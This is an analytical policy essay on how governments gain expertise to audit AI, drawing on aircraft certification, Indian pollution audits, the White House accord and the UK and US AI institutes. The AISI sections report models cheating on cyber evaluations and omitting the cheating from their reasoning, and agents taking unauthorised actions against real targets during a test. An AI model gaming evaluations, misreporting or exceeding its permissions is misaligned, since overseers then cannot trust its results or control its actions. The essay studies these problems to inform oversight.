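The government soon began recruiting engineers again. In December 2025 its personnel office announced the US Tech Force, a plan to hire about 1,000 technologists for terms of around two years. Its partners included OpenAI, Google and other technology companies. The scheme can supply skills quickly, but people on short terms take their knowledge of a system with them when they leave. An agency that oversees AI would also have to keep recruits out of decisions about companies they had worked for or hoped to join.

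### Pay, turnover and political exposure

The main obstacle to hiring in-house teams is usually the government pay scale rather than the total cost. The Public Accounts Committee reported in 2025 that about half of the digital and data posts advertised by the British civil service went unfilled in 2024. Employing 100 engineers at £150,000 each would have cost HMRC £15 million a year, less than 2 percent of what it was paying for Aspire. But HMRC worried that paying more to staff who joined from its suppliers would set a precedent across government, so it created a government-owned company to employ them. The first 228 people transferred in December 2015. HMRC still reported a 25 percent gap in the skills of its IT workforce the following year.

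Good engineers may also leave quickly. At CMS, 30 of the 45 senior posts in the marketplace office were vacant at some point, and seven people held one director's post in about four years. But contractors lose staff too, and a client may not find out until the work suffers. A government can limit the damage by having at least two people understand each important system and document how it works. That adds to the cost, and a busy team will skip it first.

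The objection that in-house teams are politically exposed is harder to answer. A new government can close a small central team in a day, as happened to 18F, whereas cancelling a large contract brings penalties and disruption. Engineers inside the department that depends on them are probably safer, because ministers can't easily do without, for example, the people who keep tax revenue coming in. Legislation could protect a team further. Neither would protect a team from a government that wants the work to stop, but a contractor would be no safer in that case.

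### How much expertise a buyer has to keep

A government can control its IT without writing all its own software. HMRC kept private suppliers for most of its IT work after it regained control, and the engineers who rescued HealthCare.gov relied on contractors throughout. A government needs enough staff to specify what it wants, check what it gets and replace a supplier that performs badly. These tasks take far fewer people than building the software, but those people have to be unusually good.

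HMRC's exit from outsourcing gives a rough idea of how many more people it takes to run systems than to take charge of them. It sought 20 senior technologists to take charge of its systems, and by 2016 it had filled 18 of those posts with permanent staff. It needed 228 people just to help run the first three services it took back.

The ability that buyers most often lack is replacing a supplier, which takes some practice at doing the work. Officials can learn to write requirements and read reports without running a system, but without that experience they can't take one over in an emergency or help a new supplier do so. A government that buys in most of its AI testing would therefore need engineers who regularly run complete tests themselves and keep the testing software in a form that another team could use.

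HMRC took from 2012 to 2020 to leave its Aspire contract, and an AI testing agency could not take that long to replace a bad supplier. It also could not count on borrowing engineers to rescue a failing evaluation. The US government could borrow engineers from technology companies to fix HealthCare.gov in 2013 because those companies had no stake in how the insurance website worked, but the people best able to rescue an AI evaluation may work for the developer whose model is being tested.

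## Aircraft certification, pollution audits and tests the regulated firm pays for

The engineers who understand a new aircraft best work for the company that wants to sell it, so the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some of them check the design on its behalf. Other regulators make firms hire outside auditors, an approach economists tested in a large experiment on factories in India. American AI developers promised in September 2026 to hire auditors too, so the record of both arrangements is directly relevant to AI.

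### How manufacturers help to certify their own aircraft

An airliner needs a type certificate, which confirms that its design meets the safety rules. The manufacturer and the FAA agree which rules apply, and the manufacturer writes certification plans that explain how it will show that each part of the aircraft complies. The FAA then examines the tests and calculations and decides whether they are good enough, or delegates this work to the manufacturer's employees. The FAA issues the certificate in either case.

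Congress has allowed aircraft regulators to delegate certification work since the 1950s. The FAA used to appoint individual engineers at each company and deal with them directly. Since 2009 it has instead authorised large manufacturers to run units of their own employees, who make decisions for the FAA while the company pays and manages them. When the FAA certified the 737 MAX, Boeing's unit had about 1,500 members, and the FAA office that supervised Boeing had about 45 staff.

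Delegation saves public money and gives the FAA access to specialists it could hardly recruit, because an expert on one kind of flight-control software may find enough work only at a manufacturer. Delegation also avoids a queue at the regulator when several companies finish designs at once. Manufacturers have their own reasons to be careful, since they have much more to lose from a crash than a prison company has from a badly run prison.

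### The 737 MAX flight-control system

Boeing launched the 737 MAX in 2011 to compete with a more fuel-efficient Airbus. The MAX's engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and sat further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved part of the tail to bring the nose back down.

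In the original design, MCAS worked only in rare high-speed manoeuvres and moved the tail by at most 0.6 degrees. It needed readings of both the wing's angle to the oncoming air and the force on the aircraft before it acted. In March 2016 Boeing extended the system to low speeds. The new version could repeatedly move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time, based on a single angle sensor. If that sensor failed, the software could keep pushing the nose down while the pilots tried to pull it up. This happened on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and 346 people died.

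The FAA at first delegated 28 of the 737 MAX's 87 certification plans to Boeing, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79, according to a 2020 report by the Transportation Department's inspector general. The New York Times reported in 2019 that staff turnover had left two relatively inexperienced FAA engineers overseeing the early work on MCAS. The agency later handed approval of the system to Boeing, the newspaper reported, and Boeing no longer had to share the details with those engineers. Boeing submitted no formal review of MCAS after making it more powerful, and the rules did not require one.

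Some of the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change to MCAS, but according to the inspector general, its key certification engineers and the officials who set pilot training requirements did not. The training officials let Boeing leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual because they believed it would hardly ever operate. Boeing had a commercial reason to keep training short, because it had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the training officials about MCAS.

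The FAA also did not know about a 2012 simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond in about four seconds. The House transportation committee found in 2020 that at least four of the Boeing employees who worked on the FAA's behalf knew about the session and that none of them told the agency.

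Official reviews disagreed about how much delegation was to blame. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, concluded in October 2019 that extensive delegation need not compromise safety if the regulator stays involved, but that in this case the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's proposed checks were adequate. The panel asked the FAA to review whether its Boeing office had enough experienced specialists. It also found signs that Boeing had put undue pressure on those of its employees who made decisions for the FAA. A committee appointed by the transportation secretary found in January 2020 that the delegation system was effective and that the FAA should improve it instead of replacing it.

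These conclusions are compatible. The FAA could delegate safely only if it could tell which plans were dangerous to delegate, and it decided which ones to delegate using an outdated description of the system.

More expertise would not have solved every problem at the FAA. The House committee described cases in which FAA managers overruled their own specialists after Boeing objected, including a dispute over how well the MAX protected its rudder cables from engine debris. After the Lion Air crash, FAA analysts estimated that the MAX fleet, if left unmodified, might suffer about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. The Ethiopian crash came three months after the estimate.

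### The reforms and their results

Congress had been pushing the FAA to delegate more. Weeks before the Lion Air crash, it passed a law requiring the agency to make full use of the authority delegated to manufacturers. The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020 partly reversed this. Manufacturers must disclose what they know about safety-critical systems, including any software that moves the aircraft without a pilot's command, or face fines. The FAA may not delegate decisions about critical features until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react. It must also approve each new member of a large manufacturer's unit, and the act makes it illegal for the company to interfere with their work.

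In February 2024, an expert panel required by the act found that Boeing had reorganised its unit in a way that made retaliation against members harder, but that managers could still punish them through pay and layoff rankings. A month earlier, a fuselage panel had blown out of a 737 MAX in flight because workers had not replaced its bolts. Mike Whitaker, then the FAA's administrator, told senators that the agency had been too hands-off, relying on audits of paperwork when it needed more inspectors in the factory.

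The FAA renewed Boeing's authority for three years from June 2025, so Boeing's employees will continue to act for the agency until at least mid-2028 unless it intervenes. In September 2025 the FAA let Boeing resume some final safety sign-offs on individual aircraft, which the agency had taken over in 2019 for the MAX and 2022 for the 787. Boeing and the FAA were to do them in alternate weeks, which gives the agency a regular sample of its own to compare with Boeing's. That same month the FAA proposed fines of $3.1 million, partly because a Boeing employee had allegedly pressed a member of the unit that acts for the FAA to approve a MAX they believed did not meet the standards, so that Boeing could keep to its delivery schedule. The law now forbids such pressure, but delivery schedules still give Boeing's employees a reason to apply it.

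### The argument that no regulator could do the work

Daniel Elwell, the FAA's acting head in March 2019, told a Senate hearing that taking all the delegated work in-house would require about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion a year. Even if Congress had paid, the FAA would have had to hire many of these employees from manufacturers, and their knowledge of current designs would gradually have become outdated.

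This is a good argument for keeping delegation but a weak one against hiring more supervisors. Elwell's figures imply a cost of $180,000 per employee, so doubling the 45-person office that supervised Boeing would have cost about $8 million a year, less than half of 1 percent of the amount he gave. Nobody can know whether 45 more engineers would have caught the change to MCAS. Requiring Boeing to report the change would have improved their chances and cost the government almost nothing.

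AI developers also change their products after outsiders have examined them. After an evaluator tests an early version of a model, the developer may train it further, connect it to new tools or weaken a safeguard that annoys customers. Requiring a new notice, and sometimes a new test, for any such change would address the failure that did most to keep the FAA uninformed. The government would still need engineers who could understand the notices and recognise which changes mattered.

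### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories likely to pollute heavily must hire a private auditor each year to measure their emissions. The auditor reports to the state's pollution regulator, which can fine a factory or close it by cutting off its water and electricity. But the factory chooses and pays the auditor, and can hire a different one the next year.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the regulator over two years. They took 473 factories and randomly put 233 of them under new rules, leaving the other 240 to hire auditors as before. For the first group:

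- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditors a flat fee, high enough to cover a proper audit.
- Independent technicians went back to about a fifth of the measurements soon after the audit and repeated them.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were closer to the technicians'.

The technicians also repeated measurements at factories under the old rules. Auditors had reported that 7 percent of these factories broke the limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke, but the technicians found that 59 percent did. Many audit reports put emissions just below the legal limit, which suggests that auditors chose numbers that would pass and still look plausible.

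Auditors assigned to factories under the new rules were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard than auditors hired by the factories under the old rules. Many audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, so better auditors cannot explain the difference. The same firm reported truthfully on a factory it was assigned but misreported the emissions of a factory that hired it.

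The factories' average emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, which is modest compared with the normal differences between factories. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which had most to fear from the regulator. Honest reports probably reduced pollution only where a factory expected the regulator to act on them, which matters for anyone who wants to copy the experiment.

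The experiment cannot show which of the new rules were effective, since every factory in the first group got all of them. Re-checking may have mattered most, or it may have achieved little without central payment. In 2015 Gujarat adopted random assignment, the cheapest of the rules to maintain.

Re-checking required few state staff. Engineering colleges supplied the technicians, and the researchers assigned the auditors and kept the data. People independent of both the factory and the auditor still had to do these jobs, so a government without outside researchers would have to find its own people. It would also need the legal power to impose an auditor on an unwilling firm, money for the pool, and officials who could act on bad results.

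A related experiment by the same economists suggests that a regulator's own knowledge makes its inspections more effective. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), they doubled the rate of inspection at some Gujarati factories, choosing the extra visits at random, and compliance improved only slightly. The regulator had already been sending inspectors to the factories it suspected most, and they estimated that inspections it chose cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. But the regulator had poor information about emissions, and the economists calculated that better monitoring would reduce pollution further.

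### Auditors under the White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed a voluntary accord on frontier models with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. According to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, each company promised to set up internal controls on its models, have an internal team check the controls, have an outside auditor or evaluator assess them, and give the results to an independent committee of its board.

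The White House set dates for this in December. The companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. They promised to have minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027 and aim to have the board committee meet by then. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

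Each company chooses its own auditor, and none of the deadlines involves the government approving the choice. The accord does not define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls this gap critical, though Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI audits and would gain from a rule requiring accreditation. The table compares the accord with the older arrangements.

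| | Aircraft certification | Gujarat, old rules | Gujarat, new rules | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the checker | Manufacturer, with FAA approval | Factory | Random assignment | Developer |
| Who pays | Manufacturer | Factory | Central pool | Normally the developer |
| Who checks the checker | FAA | Regulator, weakly | Independent technicians | Developer's board committee |
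| What a bad result can lead to | No certificate | Fine or closure | Fine or closure | Whatever the developer decides |

In every row, the accord is closer to Gujarat's old rules than to its new ones, and in the last row it is weaker than both. The White House had announced no means of enforcement, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the accord includes a statement that it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time.

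The auditors also have a narrow task. They assess whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what the controls are intended to do. A developer with weak controls could pass by running them as designed, much as the Coast Guard's contractor met the terms for a ship with structural problems. Companies must also hire auditors a month before they are required to have minimum standards for the auditors to apply.

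Anthropic has published more about its auditors than the accord requires. It announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, much the same access as its employees, and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture.

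Anthropic pays Accenture for this work. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that when the company announced the arrangement in September 2026, it acknowledged that pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture has another interest in Anthropic's success. In December 2025 the two companies announced a partnership to sell AI services to businesses, for which Accenture planned to train about 30,000 of its staff on Anthropic's models. Anthropic's own criteria for independence rule out evaluators that hold its shares or depend on it financially. Whether Accenture meets them depends on how large the partnership's business is.

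### The debate over private auditors

Supporters of private auditing can point to speed and access. The companies agreed to the accord without waiting for Congress, and no American law entitles a government tester to the employee-like access that METR now has. Private evaluators can pay specialists more than a civil service can, and several can try different methods at once. They can also survive a change of government, unlike 18F. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the self-regulatory framework a positive step in many ways but says it leaves other questions open.

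Outside reviewers with deep access have already found gaps in a developer's own monitoring that the developer could have found itself but had not. This is probably the strongest evidence for private auditing. However, these reviewers care about their reputation for independence, and the developer chose to let them in. Gujarat's old rules show how an audit market can go wrong when every firm must buy an audit and most would prefer a clean one.

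Price competition could push AI auditing the same way. An experienced technology auditor argues in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) that a credible market has to stop careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. The danger is greater in AI testing, where effort is hard to verify.

More than 100 researchers and heads of evaluation organisations proposed safeguards in an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They want developers to use several evaluators, give them the same access as senior staff, let them publish their findings with limited redactions, and not retaliate against them. They also want evaluators to have no other significant business with the developer, a condition that Accenture may not meet, and to refuse any payment that depends on what they find.

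That last condition is weaker than it looks. Gujarat's factories did not need to pay for a particular result, because auditors who hoped to be hired again knew what result the factories wanted. The letter's signatories partly address this by asking for funding that evaluators can rely on even after an unflattering report. Some of them run organisations that could receive this funding, but they also describe embedded evaluators as a complement to wider oversight, not a replacement.

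Desai would rely on the standards that accountants and security auditors have developed over decades, with conflict-of-interest disclosures and independent quality reviews. After the collapse of Enron, whose auditor had approved misleading accounts, Congress created a board in 2002 to inspect the firms that audit public companies. The board's staff reported that in 39 percent of the audits they inspected in 2024, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. Inspectors pick many audits because they look risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. But even a mature profession with detailed standards and legal liability seems to need an inspector, and the inspector needs a staff of experienced auditors.

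Critics such as Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (quoted in Duball) think only legal liability and regulation will reduce the risks. Besides offering an alternative to audits, these measures would strengthen them, because an honest report does more good when a developer faces consequences for ignoring it. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, asks whether even Anthropic's approach will produce meaningful oversight.

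A government could copy Gujarat's new rules without testing every model itself. It could charge developers a levy, use the money to pay evaluators and decide which evaluator examines which developer. Random assignment would be difficult because few organisations can evaluate a frontier model and some have ties to the developers. Officials might therefore have to choose an evaluator for each developer, and would then need to know which evaluators were good. They would face the same problem if they hired evaluators directly with public money, as the European Union does for some tests.

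Re-checking would take the most skill. In Gujarat, a technician could re-check a pollution audit by putting an instrument in the same chimney. To re-check an AI evaluation, government engineers would have to get the model, rerun some of the tests and try harder than the auditor had. The federal centre that tests models might do this if it had enough staff and access.

Suppose an auditor skimps on k tests, the government repeats a share s of all the tests at random, and its engineers recognise a poor test with probability d. The chance that they catch at least one is roughly

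1 − (1 − sd)ᵏ

If the government repeats a fifth of the tests, as in Gujarat, and its engineers always recognise poor work, an auditor who skimps on five tests has a 67 percent chance of being caught. If the engineers recognise poor work only half the time, the chance falls to 41 percent. To get back to 67 percent, they would have to repeat two-fifths of the tests, which would take twice as much computing power and time with the model.

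## The United Kingdom and a large evaluation institute inside government

Since 2023 Britain has been building a team of engineers, AISI, who can re-check developers' safety tests. AISI is part of a government department and tests models from the leading American developers, often before release. It is the fullest example so far of a state evaluating AI in-house.

### How Britain built the team

In April 2023 the British government announced £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI, and the technology investor Ian Hogarth became its chair that June. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute (AISI) in November, when Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Between October 2023 and February 2024, AISI hired 23 researchers, and by the end of that period it had begun testing models before release. It had more than 30 researchers by May 2024 and said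 it had more than 100 technical staff in mid-2026. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, gave about the same figure in an October speech.

Ordinary civil service pay would have made this growth difficult, so AISI supplements it with an allowance. In August 2026 it advertised for a *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems* at between £65,000 and £145,000, outside the pay framework that covers government technologists. The top salary is £74,605 of base pay plus a "technical allowance" of £70,395, and AISI pays pension contributions only on the base. HMRC had set up a separate company to avoid making this kind of exception to the pay scale.

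Leading developers still pay senior researchers several times as much as AISI does, so it also offers recruits early access to models, freedom from commercial pressure and a direct line to the prime minister's office. Applicants for the August post had to complete a take-home exercise and discuss it with someone already in the job. They also needed security clearance, which normally requires five years' residence in Britain and so rules out many of the people AISI might want.

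AISI takes some staff on secondment, meaning another organisation lends them and usually takes them back. This suits university researchers who want to keep their academic posts. Borrowing staff from an AI developer would be riskier, because they might be testing the work of future colleagues.

AISI's budget was £66 million a year in mid-2026. If it employed 100 technical staff at the top rate, their pay and pensions would cost about £17 million, or a quarter of the budget. The rest has to cover other staff, computing, grants and outside help, although AISI also has priority access to public supercomputers. A government that budgeted only for engineers' salaries would therefore spend far less than AISI.

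HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for AISI in October. This would raise AISI's annual budget by about 60 percent if spread over three years, or about 36 percent if spread over five.

### What AISI still gets from outside

The original taskforce relied heavily on outside groups, including the security firm Trail of Bits and ARC Evals, which later became METR. AISI kept buying outside expertise after it had its own engineers. It paid the research group Epoch AI to interview AI researchers about automating their work, and in November 2024 it offered bounties for new evaluations and for software that helps a model use its abilities. It also studied how much computing power cyber tests need with the security company Irregular, and the firm SpecterOps helped it build its hardest cyber test.

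AISI also funds outside research. In 2025 it chose 20 recipients for grants of up to £200,000 each to study how to make society more resilient to AI. Its Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems behave as intended, announced 60 grants in February 2026. By then the project's funding had reached £27 million, including money from partners. AISI says it can mobilise over £15 million in grants, but these sums cover different periods and funders, so they do not show how much of its annual budget is spent outside the institute.

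A grant can produce a method that AISI uses years later, but the researchers choose how to do the work, and AISI can't redirect them when a developer offers it a model for a few days. A contract can instead provide a skill for a particular test. AISI's staff usually run the tests themselves, which is close to what the theory of incomplete contracts supports: buying tools but running tests in-house.

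### Inspect and the tests AISI keeps private

In spring 2024 AISI released Inspect, free software for running evaluations. An engineer can use it to give a model a task and tools such as a command line, then have a second model mark the result. Inspect records each step, so another engineer can see how the model reached its answer. AISI later added a library of ready-made evaluations, tools for isolating a model from other computers, and software for searching the records.

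A firm might have built something similar, but it would have had a reason to keep the code private and charge for each use. Anyone can run Inspect, so AISI can share a test with a contractor or another government without making them depend on one supplier. Outside evaluators, including METR, have also adopted it. New staff can arrive already knowing how to use it, which makes losing an experienced engineer less disruptive.

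AISI keeps some of its tests private, however, because models could get the answers to published ones. Developers train models on large amounts of internet text, so a model may have already seen the answers, and a model with internet access may look them up. AISI also has to replace its private tests as models improve. A government could buy private tests from a firm, but it would need to know who else had seen them, and the firm might want to sell the same questions to the developers.

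### The discovery that models cheat

In AISI's cyber evaluations, a model usually has to find a string of characters hidden in a simulated computer system. It may attack the system, but only within set rules. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, which AISI published in July 2026, counts a model as cheating if it breaks those rules or goes outside the task to get the answer.

Models tried to cheat in all of AISI's cyber capability evaluations. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that the study covered five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and that one of them, GPT-5.4, tried to cheat in 14.1 percent of its runs. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less. AISI thinks the differences between models depend largely on how each developer trains them.

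A score alone would not have shown any of this, because a model that steals the answer still passes the test. In the starkest case, a mistake in AISI's setup made a test impossible to solve, and one model searched so persistently for another way that it triggered a security alert. To find out how common cheating was, staff had a second AI model read the full record of each run. They checked its judgements against examples they had found by hand and adjusted it to reduce false alarms. It could still miss cases, so AISI treats its counts as a minimum.

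Staff also had to decide what the results meant. Cheating can make a model look more capable than it is, but a model that breaks rules to reach a goal may be dangerous for that reason. Staff could not settle the matter by asking the models, which described their cheating as wrong less than half the time and sometimes seemed to have misunderstood the rules. The models' written reasoning often omitted the cheating.

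People outside government can notice such things too. METR found that another OpenAI model cheated so much during its evaluation that the cheating significantly affected the result. But a firm paid a fixed fee has less reason to look, and an official who received only the firm's scores could not tell whether it had looked.

AISI reviews the records by hand for every capability evaluation it publishes. To the best of its knowledge, no model has cheated successfully in those results. This gives only limited assurance, because undetected cheating looks the same as genuine success.

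### An accident in AISI's own tests

A week after AISI published the cheating study, its security staff noticed unusual data leaving one of its test systems. They found that AI agents, models working through a long task unsupervised, had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations on the internet. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, this happened in 10 of the 122 runs of a cyber exercise. Staff shut down the exercise within about an hour of the alert, but the activity had begun three days earlier. They found no evidence of real-world harm.

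AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters to measure the most the models could do. No person or software was watching the runs as they happened. AISI had accepted this risk with earlier models and admitted that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as models improved. Errors in the instructions also made the task harder than AISI intended.

A public institute can therefore create some of the danger it is meant to measure. It needs its own security engineers as well as evaluators, and they need the authority to stop a test. To its credit, AISI found the problem itself and published an account of it. It also planned to have METR, a private nonprofit, review the incident, so even a state with more than 100 technical staff wanted an outsider to check its work.

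### Confirming OpenAI's own rating

One of AISI's tests in 2026 used a cyber range, a simulated company network that a model tries to break into. AISI had usually left a weakness in its ranges for models to find. Its technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), describes a harder range called Zero Energy, which had no deliberate weakness. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure. The National Cyber Security Centre, the public body that advises Britain on cyber defence, reviewed the design.

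AISI tested three OpenAI models on it, including a version of GPT-6.2 Astra that it examined from 10 to 13 November, before release. The costs in the table are for model usage only.

| Model | Runs in which it broke in | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

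The models had no human help, but the conditions favoured them. OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off, so AISI warns in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that the results do not reflect what the public versions would do. No security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, as Thesis9 notes in *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

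The result bears on OpenAI's rating of its own models' cyber ability. OpenAI rates a model "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. Before releasing an earlier Astra model, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached this level. It gave GPT-6.2 Astra the Critical rating at launch in mid-November, and AISI concluded in December that its tests supported the rating for both Astra models.

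A test on one simulated network can't show that a model could break into many real ones, so AISI's evidence mainly concerns the second part of the definition. The evidence is still useful because AISI had no product to sell and had designed the test itself. A company may understate a danger that would delay a sale or exaggerate an ability that impresses customers, and outsiders usually can't tell which it has done. But a state learns more about the value of its own testers when they contradict a developer than when they agree with one.

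Twelve runs of the test at the median price come to about $2,000, which a small government agency could afford. Most of the cost was the months of skilled work beforehand. The range also did not stay difficult for long. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." A government that bought a finished set of tests might find it out of date within a few months, so governments need people who can keep building new ones.

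### Effects on releases and policy

AISI's work has changed developers' safeguards. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that AISI had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses, some of which led to fixes. That same month, Anthropic said that testing by AISI and its American counterpart had led it to restructure part of its defences. Both accounts come from the companies, which benefit from looking cooperative, though they have little reason to invent faults in their own products.

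There is much less evidence that AISI has changed a decision to release a model. Neither AISI nor the developers appear to have described a case in which AISI's findings stopped or delayed a launch. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra within about a week of AISI's test. The published results don't show whether OpenAI's safeguards were good enough to justify this or whether AISI had doubts that it could not make OpenAI act on.

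AISI's influence inside government is easier to see. After the December result, the National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their defences, and it could base that advice on evidence the state had gathered itself. The government also wants AISI to help shape technical standards for developers, and in October AISI published a first view of the practices they most urgently need. Its directors can address the prime minister directly, and in November de Zoete and Burnikell (2026) published their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*.

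None of this amounts to approving models. AISI said early on that the science was too young to certify a model as safe. That view still looks right after a year in which models cheated on its tests and quickly beat its hardest range. AISI also warns that faster releases may leave evaluators too little time for the checks they need to be confident in a result.

### Staff who come from the companies

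Much of AISI's expertise came from the firms whose models it tests. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer until September 2026, had led a team at OpenAI. Its chief scientist and research director had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. People with this background know how developers train and test models, and they may notice when a company's explanation leaves something out. They may also share the companies' assumptions, and staff who hope to join a developer later have a reason not to annoy it. Keeping recruits away from a former employer's models would reduce this risk, but AISI would then be unable to use their knowledge where it is most useful.

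AISI does not appear to publish a turnover rate, but its senior posts have changed hands quickly. Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, was its interim director in mid-2026, and by November its directors were de Zoete and Nate Burnikell. Leung gave up her full-time posts for personal reasons after more than two years as chief technology officer, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), but remains AISI's vice-chair. Changes at the top are a poor guide to how long engineers stay, and without turnover figures for engineers, outsiders cannot tell whether AISI is building up experience or constantly replacing the people who leave.

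The wider government also has ties to the developers. The package that gave AISI £120 million also created a separate laboratory for detecting biological threats, which will get up to £200 million in free model use from OpenAI and Anthropic. Ministers might think about this support when deciding whether to act on AISI's findings, even if AISI's engineers never do.

### Inspectors without a law

No British law requires developers to give AISI a model before release. AISI calls its work with Anthropic and OpenAI voluntary, and the companies decide its scope. For the cheating study, AISI did not have full access to the written reasoning of two OpenAI models, so it left them out of part of the analysis.

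A tester that depends on goodwill may hesitate to publish bad news, but AISI has published some. In September 2026 it reported that GPT-6 Astra took unauthorised actions in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. Two months later, OpenAI still gave it GPT-6.2 Astra to test. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show what would happen if AISI's findings threatened a launch. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes AISI as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow louder.

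AISI could lose some of that goodwill if it gained legal powers, because companies may speak less freely to a body that can punish them. Parliament could instead give the powers to a separate regulator and let AISI advise it, but the regulator would need enough expertise to use the advice.

In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) argued for expert institutions as well as laws by comparing the present with the 1830s. Parliament had passed laws to protect children in factories, but they achieved little because the state could not enforce them. In 1833 Parliament created an inspectorate, with four inspectors for thousands of mills. For frontier AI, Britain has built the institution before passing the laws. The factory inspectors could enter a mill without the owner's permission, whereas AISI has to ask developers for access. Narayan promised to legislate "wherever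 necessary".

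## The United States and a small federal centre that relies on partners

The American counterpart of AISI is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. It has about an eighth of AISI's budget, so it borrows experts from other federal agencies and gets help from private firms. Since mid-2026 the White House has controlled its work more closely, which is a risk of keeping evaluators inside government.

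### A small budget and frequent changes at the top

The Biden administration announced the centre in November 2023, the week of the Bletchley Park summit, and called it the US AI Safety Institute. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department laboratory that specialises in measurement and has no power to regulate AI developers. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It got its present name in autumn 2026, after President Trump told agencies to call AI "super intelligence".

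The centre has many duties for its size. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre leads unclassified tests of whether models could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. It also compares American models with foreign ones, looks for hidden malicious behaviour in rivals' systems, and helps industry write voluntary standards. It is also meant to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. This duty sits awkwardly with testing, because a finding that an American model is dangerous could strengthen the case for such regulation. Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 partly because of a similar conflict, since the commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated it.

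Congress allowed the centre up to $10 million in 2024, and Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) gives the same limit for 2026. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, also puts the centre's allocation at $10 million a year. IFP, a think tank that wants the centre to grow, says its operating budget is $15 million. The higher figure may include money from elsewhere in government, but it is less than a fifth of what AISI gets.

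CAISI does not appear to publish its staff numbers. If each employee cost $250,000 a year with benefits and overheads, $10 million would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing. If the centre spent a quarter of its budget on technical staff, as AISI might, it could afford ten technical employees. According to NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, the centre also takes guest researchers, so more people may work there than its budget pays for.

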